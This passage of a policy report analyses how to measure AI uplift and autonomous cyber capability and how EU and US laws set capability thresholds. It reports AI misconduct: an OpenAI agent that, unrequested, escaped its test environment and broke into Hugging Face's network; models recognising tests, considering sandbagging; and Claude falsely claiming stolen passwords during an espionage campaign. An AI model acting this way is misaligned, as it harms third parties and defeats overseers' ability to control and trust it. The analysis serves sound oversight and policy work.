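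Anthropic does not claim that any of these scientists intended harm, and it could not determine whether their research had a legitimate purpose, according to The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*. Press summaries sometimes went further. *AI fears hasten calls for regulation* (Gonzalez, 2026) says that "threat actors" had used the models to try to develop bioweapons, which is more than Anthropic's evidence supports.

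The cases are good evidence that skilled biologists want these models enough to evade controls, but they do not show uplift, because nobody knows how the same scientists would have done without Claude. The people Anthropic found were working scientists, whereas most trials, including the large ones, recruited novices. None of the five cases involved a novice, but Anthropic can report only the misuse it detects, so novices may have tried without being detected.

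### Where the measurements go wrong

Elicitation was probably weak in the laboratory trial. The participants with models had only four hours of training in using them, and 40 per cent never uploaded an image, although a photograph of a failed culture might have produced better advice. However, the heaviest users were no more likely than the others to succeed at growing cells. According to *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, software that lets a model plan and use other tools can raise its ability, and can even get it to give help it would otherwise refuse. A trial with an ordinary chat window may therefore fairly measure what today's novices can do with a model but underestimate what a skilled user could obtain.

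Models may also recognise that they are being tested and behave differently. Anthropic found significant rates of this awareness in Mythos 5, and it did not always appear in the model's written reasoning. For most of its biological tests, Anthropic used a version without the usual training to refuse harmful requests. That version still considered refusing or deliberately doing badly on a small fraction of the tasks, but Anthropic did not think this changed its conclusions. The problem is probably smaller in a trial like Hong and colleagues', where a beginner's questions about dying cells look like ordinary use, than in an exercise about planning an attack.

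Results from stand-in tasks can overstate or understate what novices could do in a real attack. A harmless virus may be easier to make than a dangerous one, in which case novices would do worse in a real attempt. But participants in the laboratory trial had a fixed timetable and could not ask other people for help, restrictions a real attacker might not face. Written plans are an even more distant stand-in, because graders have to guess whether each plan would work. Nobody can ethically check these substitutes against the real task, so confidence intervals never include this source of error.

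Finally, a trial's results may be out of date by the time they are published. The laboratory trial began in June 2025 with models such as OpenAI's o3 and Claude Opus 4. GPT-5 became available to participants on 7 August, 15 days before the trial ended, and the results came out in February 2026. By June 2026, Anthropic had a model that scored 56 per cent on the Virology Capabilities Test, and no published laboratory trial had tested a comparable model.

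Shorter trials would reduce the delay, and recording which steps each participant completes would give researchers more information per participant than counting the few who finish. Regulators could also require developers to run the same benchmarks on every model used in a laboratory trial. Only one large trial can currently be compared with benchmark scores, which isn't enough to predict the effect of a stronger model. A few more trials would show whether laboratory success rises with benchmark scores, and regulators could then use the cheaper benchmarks to decide when an expensive trial is worth running.

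## How tools and autonomous execution change the threshold

In the trials described so far, people did the work with advice from a model. A model with tools can do much of the work itself. It can run a command, use the result to select its next step, and continue this way for hours. This matters most in computer security, where nearly every stage of an attack takes place on a computer.

Researchers can still compare people with and without such a model, but they learn less from the comparison. If a model working alone completes an attack in 30 per cent of attempts, a novice who could never do it gains 30 percentage points just by starting the model. That uplift is the model's own success rate, which testers can measure without recruiting novices. An expert who already succeeds nine times out of ten may gain nothing in ability but save two days of work. The measured uplift would then be zero,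 even though the saved time is the expert's reason for using the model.

More useful measures here include the completion rate (the share of attempts in which the model reaches its goal) and the cost per success (the average cost of an attempt divided by the completion rate). A model that costs $100 per attempt and succeeds 30 per cent of the time costs about $333 per success. Testers also need to record how much human time and skill the work still takes, since a novice can do little with a system that needs an expert's advice every hour.

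### The 32-step attack

In *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, AISI estimates that a person would take 20 hours to complete "The Last Ones", the 32-step simulated network attack. *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, AISI's paper on the simulation, gives 14 hours for an expert, so the human baseline is uncertain.

Claude Opus 4.6 completed 16 steps on average. In April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview averaged 22 and became the first model to finish, in 3 of 10 attempts. A later version finished in 6 of 10, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*

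AISI ran the models without human attackers, so the last two columns of this table are inferences.

| Result | What it could mean for a novice | What it could mean for an expert |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6: 16 of 32 steps on average | An unfinished attack that the novice probably cannot continue | A head start worth less than half of the work |
| Mythos Preview, April: finished 3 of 10 | A complete attack in about one attempt in three | Some attacks done entirely, and a head start in the rest |
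| Mythos Preview, later version: finished 6 of 10 | A complete attack more often than not | Mostly choosing targets, checking results and rescuing failed attempts |

Opus 4.6's head start is smaller than its step count suggests because the later steps take longer. The best attempt by any model up to February 2026 completed 22 steps, which represented only about 6 of the expert's 14 hours. Mythos Preview's average of 22 includes three complete attacks. Its seven failures must therefore have averaged about 18 steps:

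(10 × 22 − 3 × 32) ÷ 7 ≈ 18

An expert who had to take over one of those would still have had most of the work to do.

Ten attempts is also a small sample. Three successes are compatible with a true completion rate of about 7 to 65 per cent, and six with about 26 to 88 per cent, so the later version's higher score is weak evidence of improvement by itself. Better evidence is that the later version also completed AISI's other range, a simulated attack on industrial equipment, in 3 of 10 attempts, while the April version had never completed it.

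A novice could make up for a low completion rate by trying repeatedly. If each attempt independently had a 30 per cent chance of success, five attempts would give an 83 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. But on a real network, a failed attempt might alert the defenders. The Last Ones had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, and the models started with access to the network. A novice would have to get that access, set up the software and find a model whose safeguards did not block the work. AISI concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks that somebody had already entered.

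### A network with stronger defences

AISI then built a harder range called Zero Energy, which simulates the network of a company doing sensitive commercial research. It has stronger security controls than The Last Ones and, unlike that range, no deliberately planted route to success. On 1 December 2026, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that two OpenAI models had solved it in every completed run. The run counts in the table come from Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, and the times and costs come from Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026).

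| Model | Completed runs solved | Median time | Median cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

Neither Astra model failed, so their completion rates are the same, but their costs per success differ. At these prices, $10,000 would pay for about 23 successes with GPT-6 Astra and 59 with its successor. That difference would matter to an attacker who wanted to hit many companies, but a threshold based only on completion rate would not reflect it.

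The models received only an objective, so directing them took almost no skill once AISI had set everything up. AISI had also disabled the models' safeguards and given them more access to internal systems than it intended, although they had no login credentials. The network ran automated protection software but had no human or AI security team to respond to the attack.

Peter Haigh of the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the British government's cyber defence agency, warned against reading the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation. He said in Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* that it also isn't evidence that a model could evade a capable security team. But he thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some British company networks unaided, Help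 Net Security reports. AISI calls its findings "a floor, not a ceiling" in The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026), because bigger budgets, better software around the model or human guidance might all improve the results.

Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that the range took five months to build and that AISI had predicted no model released in 2026 would solve it. A law that named a specific test could therefore become useless within a year, because every new model would pass it. A better law would describe the ability and let a regulator choose the test.

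### Time horizons and their limits

Time horizons put results from many tasks on a single scale. Testers estimate how long each task takes a skilled person, then find the task length at which a model succeeds at a chosen rate, often 50 or 80 per cent. For example, AISI estimated that Claude Sonnet 4.5 would succeed 80 per cent of the time on cyber tasks that take an expert 16 minutes.

METR produces the best-known estimates, which cover software engineering. AISI calculates from METR's results that the 80 per cent horizon has doubled every 4.2 months since late 2024, or grown about sevenfold a year. AISI's own cyber horizon is growing at a similar rate. AISI estimated its doubling time at 8 months in November 2025 and at 4.7 months by February 2026. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 have since exceeded both trends.

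A two-hour horizon does not mean that a model can do anything a person does in two hours. Some tasks that are quick for people are hard for models, and vice versa. METR measures the horizon on a broader range of work than hacking, though the two are related. A long horizon therefore suggests that a model can sustain a complex task, but does not show that it could break into a network.

The estimates are also least reliable for the most capable models. AISI's cyber suite had only six tasks of eight hours or more, and experts had timed only a few of those. Mythos Preview completed all six every time. When a model completes the longest tasks available, testers know that its time horizon is long, but not how long. Time horizons are therefore useful for deciding when to build harder tests, but a regulator should not base a fine on a difference of an hour or two.

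### The same model above and below a line

The result also depends on how long testers let a model work, a limit they usually set in tokens. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that raising the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens per task increased the estimated horizon of the strongest models from roughly 2 hours to 14. If a law set its threshold at 8 hours, these models would fall below it at the lower token limit and above it at the higher one. The 14-hour figure is partly an extrapolation, because the longest task AISI had described in its suite took 12 hours.

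No model finished The Last Ones with a limit below 30 million tokens, so Mythos Preview would have had a completion rate of zero in a test limited to 10 million.

An attacker can buy more running time for a model without gaining any technical skill. *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* found that letting a model use 100 million tokens instead of 10 million improved performance by up to 59 per cent and required "no specific technical sophistication from the operator". A novice with a few hundred dollars might therefore get better results than an expert who stops the model early.

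More running time cannot make every model dangerous. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* found that performance levelled off beyond a certain number of tokens. It estimates that a developer who cuts training compute tenfold must use about 25 times as much compute when running the model to compensate, and that smaller models benefit less from extra running time on long tasks. AISI saw no levelling off up to 100 million tokens on its ranges, possibly because those tasks are long and let a model check whether each step has worked.

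Tools matter because a model without them can only give a person commands to type, not run them itself, so the person's skill limits the result. The software that connects a model to its tools, often called a harness or scaffold, also determines what information the model retains over a long task and what happens when a step fails.

The number of agents, meaning running copies of a model with their tools, matters too. Several agents can attempt the same task separately, which improves the odds that one succeeds, or divide the work and share what they find. A test of one agent may understate what a hundred could do. It is hard to say by how much, because copies of one model may all get stuck at the same point.

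### Model, system or deployment

A rule could apply to the model, to the system (the model with its tools, running budget and any other agents), or to the deployment (the system as particular users receive it, with its safeguards and monitoring). Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026), a report by an American consultancy that sells cyber services, argues that risk increasingly depends on the full system and that judging models in isolation understates it.

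The test results support that view, but a law that applied only to systems would be hard to operate. Customers can build many systems from one model, most of them unrelated to security, and the developer never sees many of them. Duties such as vetting users fit better at deployment, because the same model can refuse a stranger and help a trusted defender. But a rule about deployments alone would not cover a model that its developer uses only internally. It would also do little about open-weight models, whose users can build whatever they like. Haigh expects open models with cyber abilities comparable to Astra's to appear during 2027.

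The threshold should therefore apply to the model, and testers should assess it inside the strongest system that an attacker could realistically build. The duties can then vary with the deployment. A test report would have to state the tools, the running budget, the number of agents and which safeguards were on. A budget in money would be better than one in tokens, because an attacker's limit is usually money and the same sum buys more running time as prices fall. A model could then cross the threshold after release without any change to its weights, so developers would need to repeat the test.

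OpenAI's Critical level for cyber already covers attacks on well-defended systems without a human directing each stage. The definition does not refer to novices or a baseline, so it is a threshold for autonomous ability more than for uplift. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached this level. By Astra's release on 3 September, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) stated that the model met it.

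Some of the evidence was Astra's score of 100 per cent on a benchmark for turning known flaws into working attacks. Because the model might have seen those flaws in training, OpenAI built another test from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. Astra did much better on it than GPT-5.6 Sol and also used two flaws that nobody had reported. These results came from a version with special access for defenders, not the one ordinary customers get by default, so OpenAI's designation describes what the model can do with tools and fewer restrictions.

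An outside test suggests slightly weaker capabilities. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* (2026) found that Astra could consistently find and exploit serious flaws in a range of targets, but did not succeed against fully hardened ones. It scored 52 per cent for avoiding detection, compared with 51 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Whether Astra belongs at the Critical level therefore depends partly on how strong defences must be for a system to count as well protected. OpenAI's decision to apply the stricter level is reasonable given Astra's later results on Zero Energy, but a law would need a clearer definition of a well-protected system.

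### The GTG-1002 campaign

In November 2025 Anthropic reported a spying campaign by a group it calls GTG-1002 and believes is sponsored by the Chinese state. Booz Allen cites it as the first reported large-scale espionage campaign conducted almost entirely by AI. The attackers used Claude against about 30 organisations and broke into a few. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the work and that people stepped in for perhaps four to six important decisions in each operation. Claude also made mistakes, such as claiming to have obtained passwords that did not work.

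A state-backed group could presumably have attacked these organisations without a model, so its uplift in ability may have been small. But if people did only 10 to 20 per cent of the work, the same staff could in principle run five to ten times as many operations. That estimate is an upper limit, because somebody had to check Claude's false claims. It also relies on Anthropic's account of its own product, and outsiders cannot see the records.

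More recent British evidence is consistent with this. IBTimes UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears* reports that the NCSC has recorded a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September 2026. The attacks had become faster, cheaper and more persistent, but they exploited familiar weaknesses, and the tools gave the attackers no capabilities that ordinary attackers lacked. According to ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*, the NCSC received more reports of such attacks in November than in the previous six months combined, though some of that increase may reflect greater attention to the problem.

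A regulator who asked only whether the model let people do something they could not do before would find little uplift in either case, and would miss a large change in cost per success and human time. When uplift is defined for cyber thresholds, "ability to complete a task" should therefore include how many times a person can complete it in a month.

### An attack that nobody requested

The intrusion at Hugging Face in July 2026 is harder to fit into any definition of uplift. OpenAI's own agents carried it out, but nobody at OpenAI had asked for the attack, and no outside criminal was involved. According to Booz Allen, the model discovered new vulnerabilities by itself, escaped its test environment and broke into Hugging Face's working network.

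Uplift is how much a model adds to what a person can do, but in this incident no person was attempting the harmful task. A trial comparing novices with and without the model therefore could not capture what happened. Neither vetting customers nor filtering for malicious requests would have prevented it, because the developer itself was running the agents and nobody made a malicious request.

The agents still needed the ability to find and exploit flaws to break in. But ability alone doesn't predict how often a model will do something harmful that nobody requested, so testers have to measure that tendency separately.

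### Whether autonomy needs its own threshold

California's SB 53 defines catastrophic risk to include expert help with CBRN weapons and, separately, cyberattacks and certain crimes that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight. The separate clause on autonomy is a sensible addition, but the two clauses leave a gap. In the GTG-1002 campaign, people chose the targets and approved the main stages. If a similar campaign caused catastrophic damage, the developer could argue that the human oversight was meaningful, and the clause on expert help would not apply because it covers only CBRN weapons. The FRONTIER Act would cover that case because it includes help with cyber weapons.

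An autonomy threshold can share a test with a misuse threshold to avoid duplicating work, because a run on Zero Energy shows that a model can complete an attack, whether a criminal starts it or the model does so unprompted. The thresholds should still be separate because the two dangers call for different duties. Refusals and vetted access limit misuse, and they matter most once outsiders can use the model. Protection against unprompted attacks depends on isolating agents, limiting their permissions, monitoring them and being able to stop them. Developers have to start these measures when they first give a capable model tools, which may be months before release.

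An autonomy threshold should state what a model can complete without human help, given a specified budget and set of tools. Testing for this requires no human comparison group. A low rate of unrequested attacks in testing should not exempt a capable model, because models sometimes recognise tests and behave differently. SB 53's minimum level of harm would also be a poor trigger for duties during testing. The Hugging Face intrusion probably fell far short of that level, even though the agents had already broken into another company's systems.

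## Where capability thresholds stand in law

Capability thresholds already appear in law, but they rarely decide which developers a law covers. The EU's AI Act, the state laws of California, New York and Illinois, and the proposed federal FRONTIER Act all use training compute to decide this, and most also use revenue or spending. A covered developer must then assess what its models can do, usually against thresholds it wrote itself. The executive order that President Trump signed on 2 June 2026 instead selects models by testing their cyber abilities, but developers can decline the review that follows.

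### Risk tiers in the European Union

The AI Act's strictest rules for general-purpose models apply to those with "high-impact capabilities", which match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model has them if its training used more than 10^25 operations. The European Commission can also designate a model below that threshold if its abilities or reach are comparable, for example after a warning from the Act's panel of independent scientists. The Act can therefore cover a small distilled model that the American compute thresholds would miss.

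The Act contains only general duties, such as testing the model and reducing systemic risks. The Commission published a more detailed Code of Practice in July 2025. Signing is voluntary, but companies that don't sign must show in some other way that they comply with the Act. Most leading Western developers signed, but Meta refused and xAI accepted only the chapter on safety and security.

Under that chapter, developers must always assess four risks: CBRN weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control over a model, and harmful manipulation. The Code's descriptions of the first two include significantly lowering barriers for malicious actors, which means uplift, though they don't use the word. The Code also lists human uplift studies among the methods developers can use, but doesn't require one or specify a baseline.

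For each risk, the developer writes its own "risk tiers". These must be measurable and refer to capabilities, and at least one must lie beyond what the model can currently do. If the remaining risk is unacceptable, the developer must add safeguards before going further, or restrict or withdraw the model. The Code normally requires outside evaluators, but exempts a developer that has looked for qualified ones and found none. The Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can evaluate a model itself, order the developer to restrict or recall it, and fine the company up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

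### California, New York and Illinois

California relies much more on disclosure. According to AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), an archived copy of the law, a developer with more than $500 million in revenue the year before must write, publish and follow a safety framework. The framework must describe the developer's capability thresholds, safeguards and use of outside assessors, and how test results affect decisions to release a model or use it extensively inside the company. Before a release, the developer must publish a summary of its risk assessments. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the risks from internal use, normally every three months, but these aren't made public.

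No state official approves the thresholds, and the law doesn't require a developer to hold back a model that crosses one. But the developer must comply with its own framework, so a promise to hold back becomes enforceable, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. This gives companies a reason to write vaguely. A company that promised to act on "meaningful uplift" could dispute whether a model's uplift was meaningful, but if it promised to delay any model that raised novices' success by 10 percentage points, a single study could show that it had broken the promise. Companies can also rewrite a promise that has become inconvenient, as long as they publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

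*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, Singer and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing the law, describes the law's approach, in which companies design their own precautions and disclose the evidence because they know most about the technology, and public bodies check their claims. The law is also meant to produce evidence for later laws. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, similarly calls mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can.

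That is a good argument for keeping numerical limits out of a statute, but a weaker one for letting each company choose its own baseline and group of users. Those choices don't become obsolete every few months, and without common ones nobody can compare two companies' reports.

From 1 January 2027, California's Department of Technology will recommend each year whether to update the definitions of frontier models and developers. The legislature acknowledged in the law's findings that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, might one day pose catastrophic risks and require another law.

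New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and follows the same pattern. It gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with 15 days in California, and sets up an oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Illinois' SB 315 adds annual independent audits.

### What the FRONTIER Act would add

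Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican from California, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat from Massachusetts, introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July 2026. The U.S. House of Representatives text has three tiers, and developers in the higher ones must also meet the duties of those below:

- Any developer that has trained a model with more than 10^26 operations publishes a report on each new model and notifies the government of serious incidents.
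- A large developer, with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over the previous 36 months, also publishes a safety framework, registers with the government and hires an independent auditor every year.
- A very large developer, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over the same period, must also keep a licensed verifier.

Because a company has to meet both conditions, an investor-funded laboratory could spend $20 billion in three years, earn $40 million and stay in the lowest tier. If it earned $4 billion, it would be in the middle tier and still need no verifier. A new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, could raise the compute, revenue and spending thresholds but not lower them. The bill requires the official to consider efficiency gains, which would normally be a reason to lower the compute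 threshold because they let developers reach the same capability with less compute.

*11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that the bill would set obligations according to what a system can do. A summary from the bill's sponsors, quoted in *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (Ripon Advance, 2026), describes requirements that vary with the size of the developer, which is closer to the bill's text.

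Capability matters at the next stage, when a large developer identifies its own risk thresholds, assesses whether each model exceeds them, and uses the results to decide whether to release the model or use it internally. The developer must also have a third party assess the risk of exceeding the thresholds and the quality of the safeguards. Unlike California, the federal government would write minimum requirements for these frameworks, within 180 days of the bill becoming law.

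The annual audit checks only whether the developer followed its framework, so a company with a very lax framework could pass every year. The verifier has the harder job of judging whether the framework, the company's governance and its safeguards are good enough for the benefits of its models to outweigh their catastrophic risk. It would have access to unredacted records at any time, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary*. If it found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce.

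The Secretary could then suspend or restrict the model. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one up to 90, and renewal would require a new finding. The developer could demand a quick hearing, where the Secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to court. Defying an order could cost up to $10 million per violation per day, ten times the maximum for breaching the other duties. No other federal official could restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk. That limit might have affected the government's use of export controls against a model in June 2026.

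The two lower tiers mostly require disclosure. The top tier goes further, because a private body would judge whether a company's precautions were adequate, and the emergency orders would apply to developers of any size.

| Regime | Who comes under it | What they must assess | Who sets the capability threshold | Who checks | What follows from crossing it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and Code | Developers of models with high-impact capabilities, presumed above 10^25 operations | Systemic risks, including weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and manipulation | The developer, in measurable tiers | Outside evaluators in most cases, and the AI Office | More safeguards, or a restricted or withdrawn model |
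| California SB 53 | Developers above 10^26 operations, with fuller duties above $500 million in revenue | Catastrophic risk, including from internal use | The developer | No compulsory outside assessor; the Attorney General enforces | Whatever the developer's framework promises |
| New York RAISE Act | Large developers above 10^26 operations | Similar to California | The developer | A state oversight office | Similar to California |
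| Illinois SB 315 | Large developers above 10^26 operations | Similar to California | The developer | An independent auditor every year | Similar to California |
| FRONTIER Act (proposed) | Developers above 10^26 operations, in three tiers | Catastrophic risk | The developer, within federal minimum requirements | An auditor, and a licensed verifier for the largest | The developer decides on release, unless an emergency order intervenes |
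| Executive Order 14409 | Developers whose models show enough cyber ability on a government benchmark | Cyber ability | Federal agencies | Federal agencies | Up to 30 days' early access for the government, if the developer agrees |

### The order of 2 June 2026

Executive Order 14409, on promoting advanced AI innovation and security, is the only regime in the table where the government both sets and applies the threshold. If a system qualifies as a "covered frontier model" on the agencies' partly classified benchmark, its developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before sharing the model with other trusted partners. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* notes that the order explicitly rules out using this framework to impose licences, advance clearance or permits.

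The agencies were supposed to settle the details by 1 August. It is unclear whether they did, because in mid-November MeriTalk still described the framework as something the order required them to develop.

Agencies cannot run a benchmark on an unreleased model unless the developer lets them, so they need the developer's cooperation even to find out whether the order covers the model. The order is also limited to cyber ability, so a model that was mediocre at hacking but could help a novice grow a dangerous virus would not be covered, however much uplift it gave.

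Choosing cyber ability makes sense for such a short review. GPT-6 Astra's median run on AISI's hardest simulated network took less than two days. The laboratory trial of novices described earlier lasted eight weeks, not counting recruitment and analysis. In 30 days, a government can test whether a model completes an attack by itself, but it would have to judge biological uplift from benchmarks and expert opinion.

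A secret test causes few problems while participation is voluntary, because a developer that disagrees with the agencies' classification can decline the review. If an unfavourable result could delay a product, the company would have a strong claim to know what it had failed, and its competitors would want to know that they had taken the same test. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* describes an earlier bill, from autumn 2025, that offers a partial solution. The Department of Energy would run standardised evaluations, some of them classified, on models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The tests could stay secret, but every company could work out whether it had to take them. A mandatory version of the June order could go further by disclosing the ability being tested while keeping the tasks classified.

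### Government reviewers and private verifiers

MeriTalk reports that the American AI Security Act, introduced on 10 November by Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, would require developers to give the National Security Agency (NSA) access to covered models before release. The agency would have 30 days, with a possible extension of another 30, to look for abilities that could enable serious cyber threats or help with chemical, biological or radiological weapons. Developers would generally have to carry out the agency's recommendations before releasing a model, but could go ahead if the government missed its deadline.

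This is the closest current proposal to a licence based on capability. Gottheimer argues that private testing organisations can help developers but lack the capacity and security clearances to replace the government. The point about clearances is persuasive for weapons, since an evaluator may need classified knowledge to recognise when a model's help is dangerous. The point about capacity is more doubtful, because the NSA could also be short of staff. Models could then reach the public before their review was finished, or the NSA might approve them after a superficial review to prevent this.

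The FRONTIER Act would rely on private verifiers. Each would submit a plan describing its benchmarks and methods, and would have to satisfy the Under Secretary that it was independent of the AI industry. A verifier would lose its licence if its methods became obsolete. It would also lose its licence if models it had verified turned out to have inadequate safeguards, unless it had identified the problem and the developer had ignored its advice.

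That rule makes it risky for verifiers to be lenient, but they would also have a commercial reason to be, because developers choose their own verifiers and very few companies would need one. With six developers and three verifiers, for example, each verifier would have two clients on average, and losing one could halve its business. The bill would require verifiers to disclose their funding and the Government Accountability Office to report every year on their independence, evidently to counter this pressure. Having the Under Secretary assign verifiers to developers would address the problem more directly.

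Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), a law firm's note, describes a variation that Anthropic has shared with members of Congress. Evaluators registered with the Department of Commerce would regularly review each covered developer. The department could block a model only by asking a federal judge in Washington, and only if the model posed a near-term risk of catastrophic harm from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or its own escape from control. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary could act first and defend the decision afterwards. Going to a judge first protects a company better against a mistaken or political order, but it delays action when a model is already causing harm. Anthropic has an interest in that protection because it is one of the companies the order would restrain.

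Anthropic's draft is broader in one respect. The June 2026 framework on which it is based covers a developer of very large models if the developer either earns more than $500 million a year from AI or spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research. The investor-funded laboratory that remained in the FRONTIER Act's lowest tier would therefore be fully covered.

### Evaluation methods that do not yet exist

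All of these proposals need tests that give similar results when different evaluators run them. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (June 2026) examined OpenAI's published blueprint for a federal framework. It found that the most important requirements, including evaluations of severe risk and third-party audits, relied on methods that did not yet exist. The blueprint presented its obligations as a list, but some could not begin until others were complete. Ziosi and colleagues also conclude that California needs a stronger system of evaluators.

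The FRONTIER Act would be vulnerable to the same criticism. The Under Secretary would have 180 days to write rules for verifiers, who would each propose their own methods. Before granting a licence, the Under Secretary would have to find every element of a verifier's plan adequate to "ensure" that the models it assessed had acceptable safeguards. No verifier could meet a literal reading of this requirement for biological weapons, because the results of the largest laboratory trial so far were consistent with models raising novices' success substantially or not at all. To start the system, an official would have to interpret the requirement generously and grant licences that implied more assurance than the evidence supported.

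It would be more realistic to start with the better-developed tests. Verifiers could be strict about model-weight security, monitoring and incident response, which auditors already know how to inspect in other industries, and about cyber ability, which has good tests. Until there are enough trials to support a firm judgement on biological uplift, they could report the range of plausible effects and how they reached it.

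### Incidents as a trigger

Several of these texts also impose duties after an incident, whatever the model's measured capability. Their definitions of an incident differ considerably, as the intrusion at Hugging Face shows.

| Text | Would OpenAI have had to report it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Probably not | Loss of control counts only if it causes death or bodily injury |
| FRONTIER Act | Probably | Loss of control counts by itself |
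| AI Kill Switch Act | Probably not | The bill excludes incidents during structured testing and systems that the company doesn't offer to others |

California's injury condition also applies to stolen model weights. If someone stole a frontier model capable of building cyberattacks, the developer would not have to report the theft as a critical incident until somebody was hurt. The FRONTIER Act drops the condition in both cases. Both texts separately cover a model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring, except during a test designed to provoke such behaviour. That provision might apply to some parts of an intrusion like this one.

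Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act two days after OpenAI disclosed the breach. It would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to slow down or shut off a system after an incident. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the bill might not cover that breach, both because it began in an internal evaluation and because it involved a model OpenAI had not released. The bill's coverage does not depend on capability either. It generally applies to systems that took more than $100 million of computing power to develop and earn at least $500 million a year, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *House Lawmakers Introduce Bipartisan AI Kill Switch Bill*.

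### Congress in early December 2026

The FRONTIER Act grew out of the Great American AI Act, a 269-page draft that Obernolte and Trahan released on 4 June. The Institute for Law & AI called the draft the best attempt so far to design a federal framework for frontier AI. Saxena reports that Obernolte and Trahan later split it into 11 bills and introduced the safety provisions separately. In September, Obernolte hoped for a committee hearing on the FRONTIER Act in November and a floor vote in December.

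The midterm elections then changed the bargaining by giving Democrats majorities of at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Obernolte still hopes the House will approve one of the summer's AI bills before the new Congress meets on 3 January, according to Vedomosti's *Республиканцы в США пытаются закрепить слабое регулирование ИИ* (2026), a Russian news report from 24 November. The bill it describes would establish CAISI by law and give it $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029. Establishing CAISI by law was part of the wider June draft, not the FRONTIER Act, so the report is no evidence that the FRONTIER Act is close to a vote. Any bill that has not passed by 3 January lapses, and its supporters must reintroduce it.

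The main dispute is over how far federal law should override state law. As introduced, the FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing new substantive obligations on developers concerning transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits and verification, or incident reporting. Trahan's office names the California, New York and Illinois laws as the bill's targets. The law firm DLA Piper had already warned in *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) that the June draft could override all three. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that on 19 November Trahan released an outline, but not the full text, of a new version that would override only weaker state laws. Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that the new version would also expand incident reporting and add disclosures and audits for AI systems that help build their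 successors. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and Trahan might proceed without him.

On the same day, Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and Republican Celeste Maloy published an outline of a rival plan, the SAFE AI Act, which would require safety frameworks and incident reports, fine violators and let the government stop a model that posed a serious and immediate danger. States could adopt stronger rules, according to the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). The sponsors released a draft of the full text on 2 December, according to a Targeted News Service notice. Lieu, whom House Democrats have elected to their fourth-ranking post, wants his Kill Switch bill passed before January and is drafting another on testing, audits and disclosure. He has said he would reject federal standards that prevent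 states from going further.

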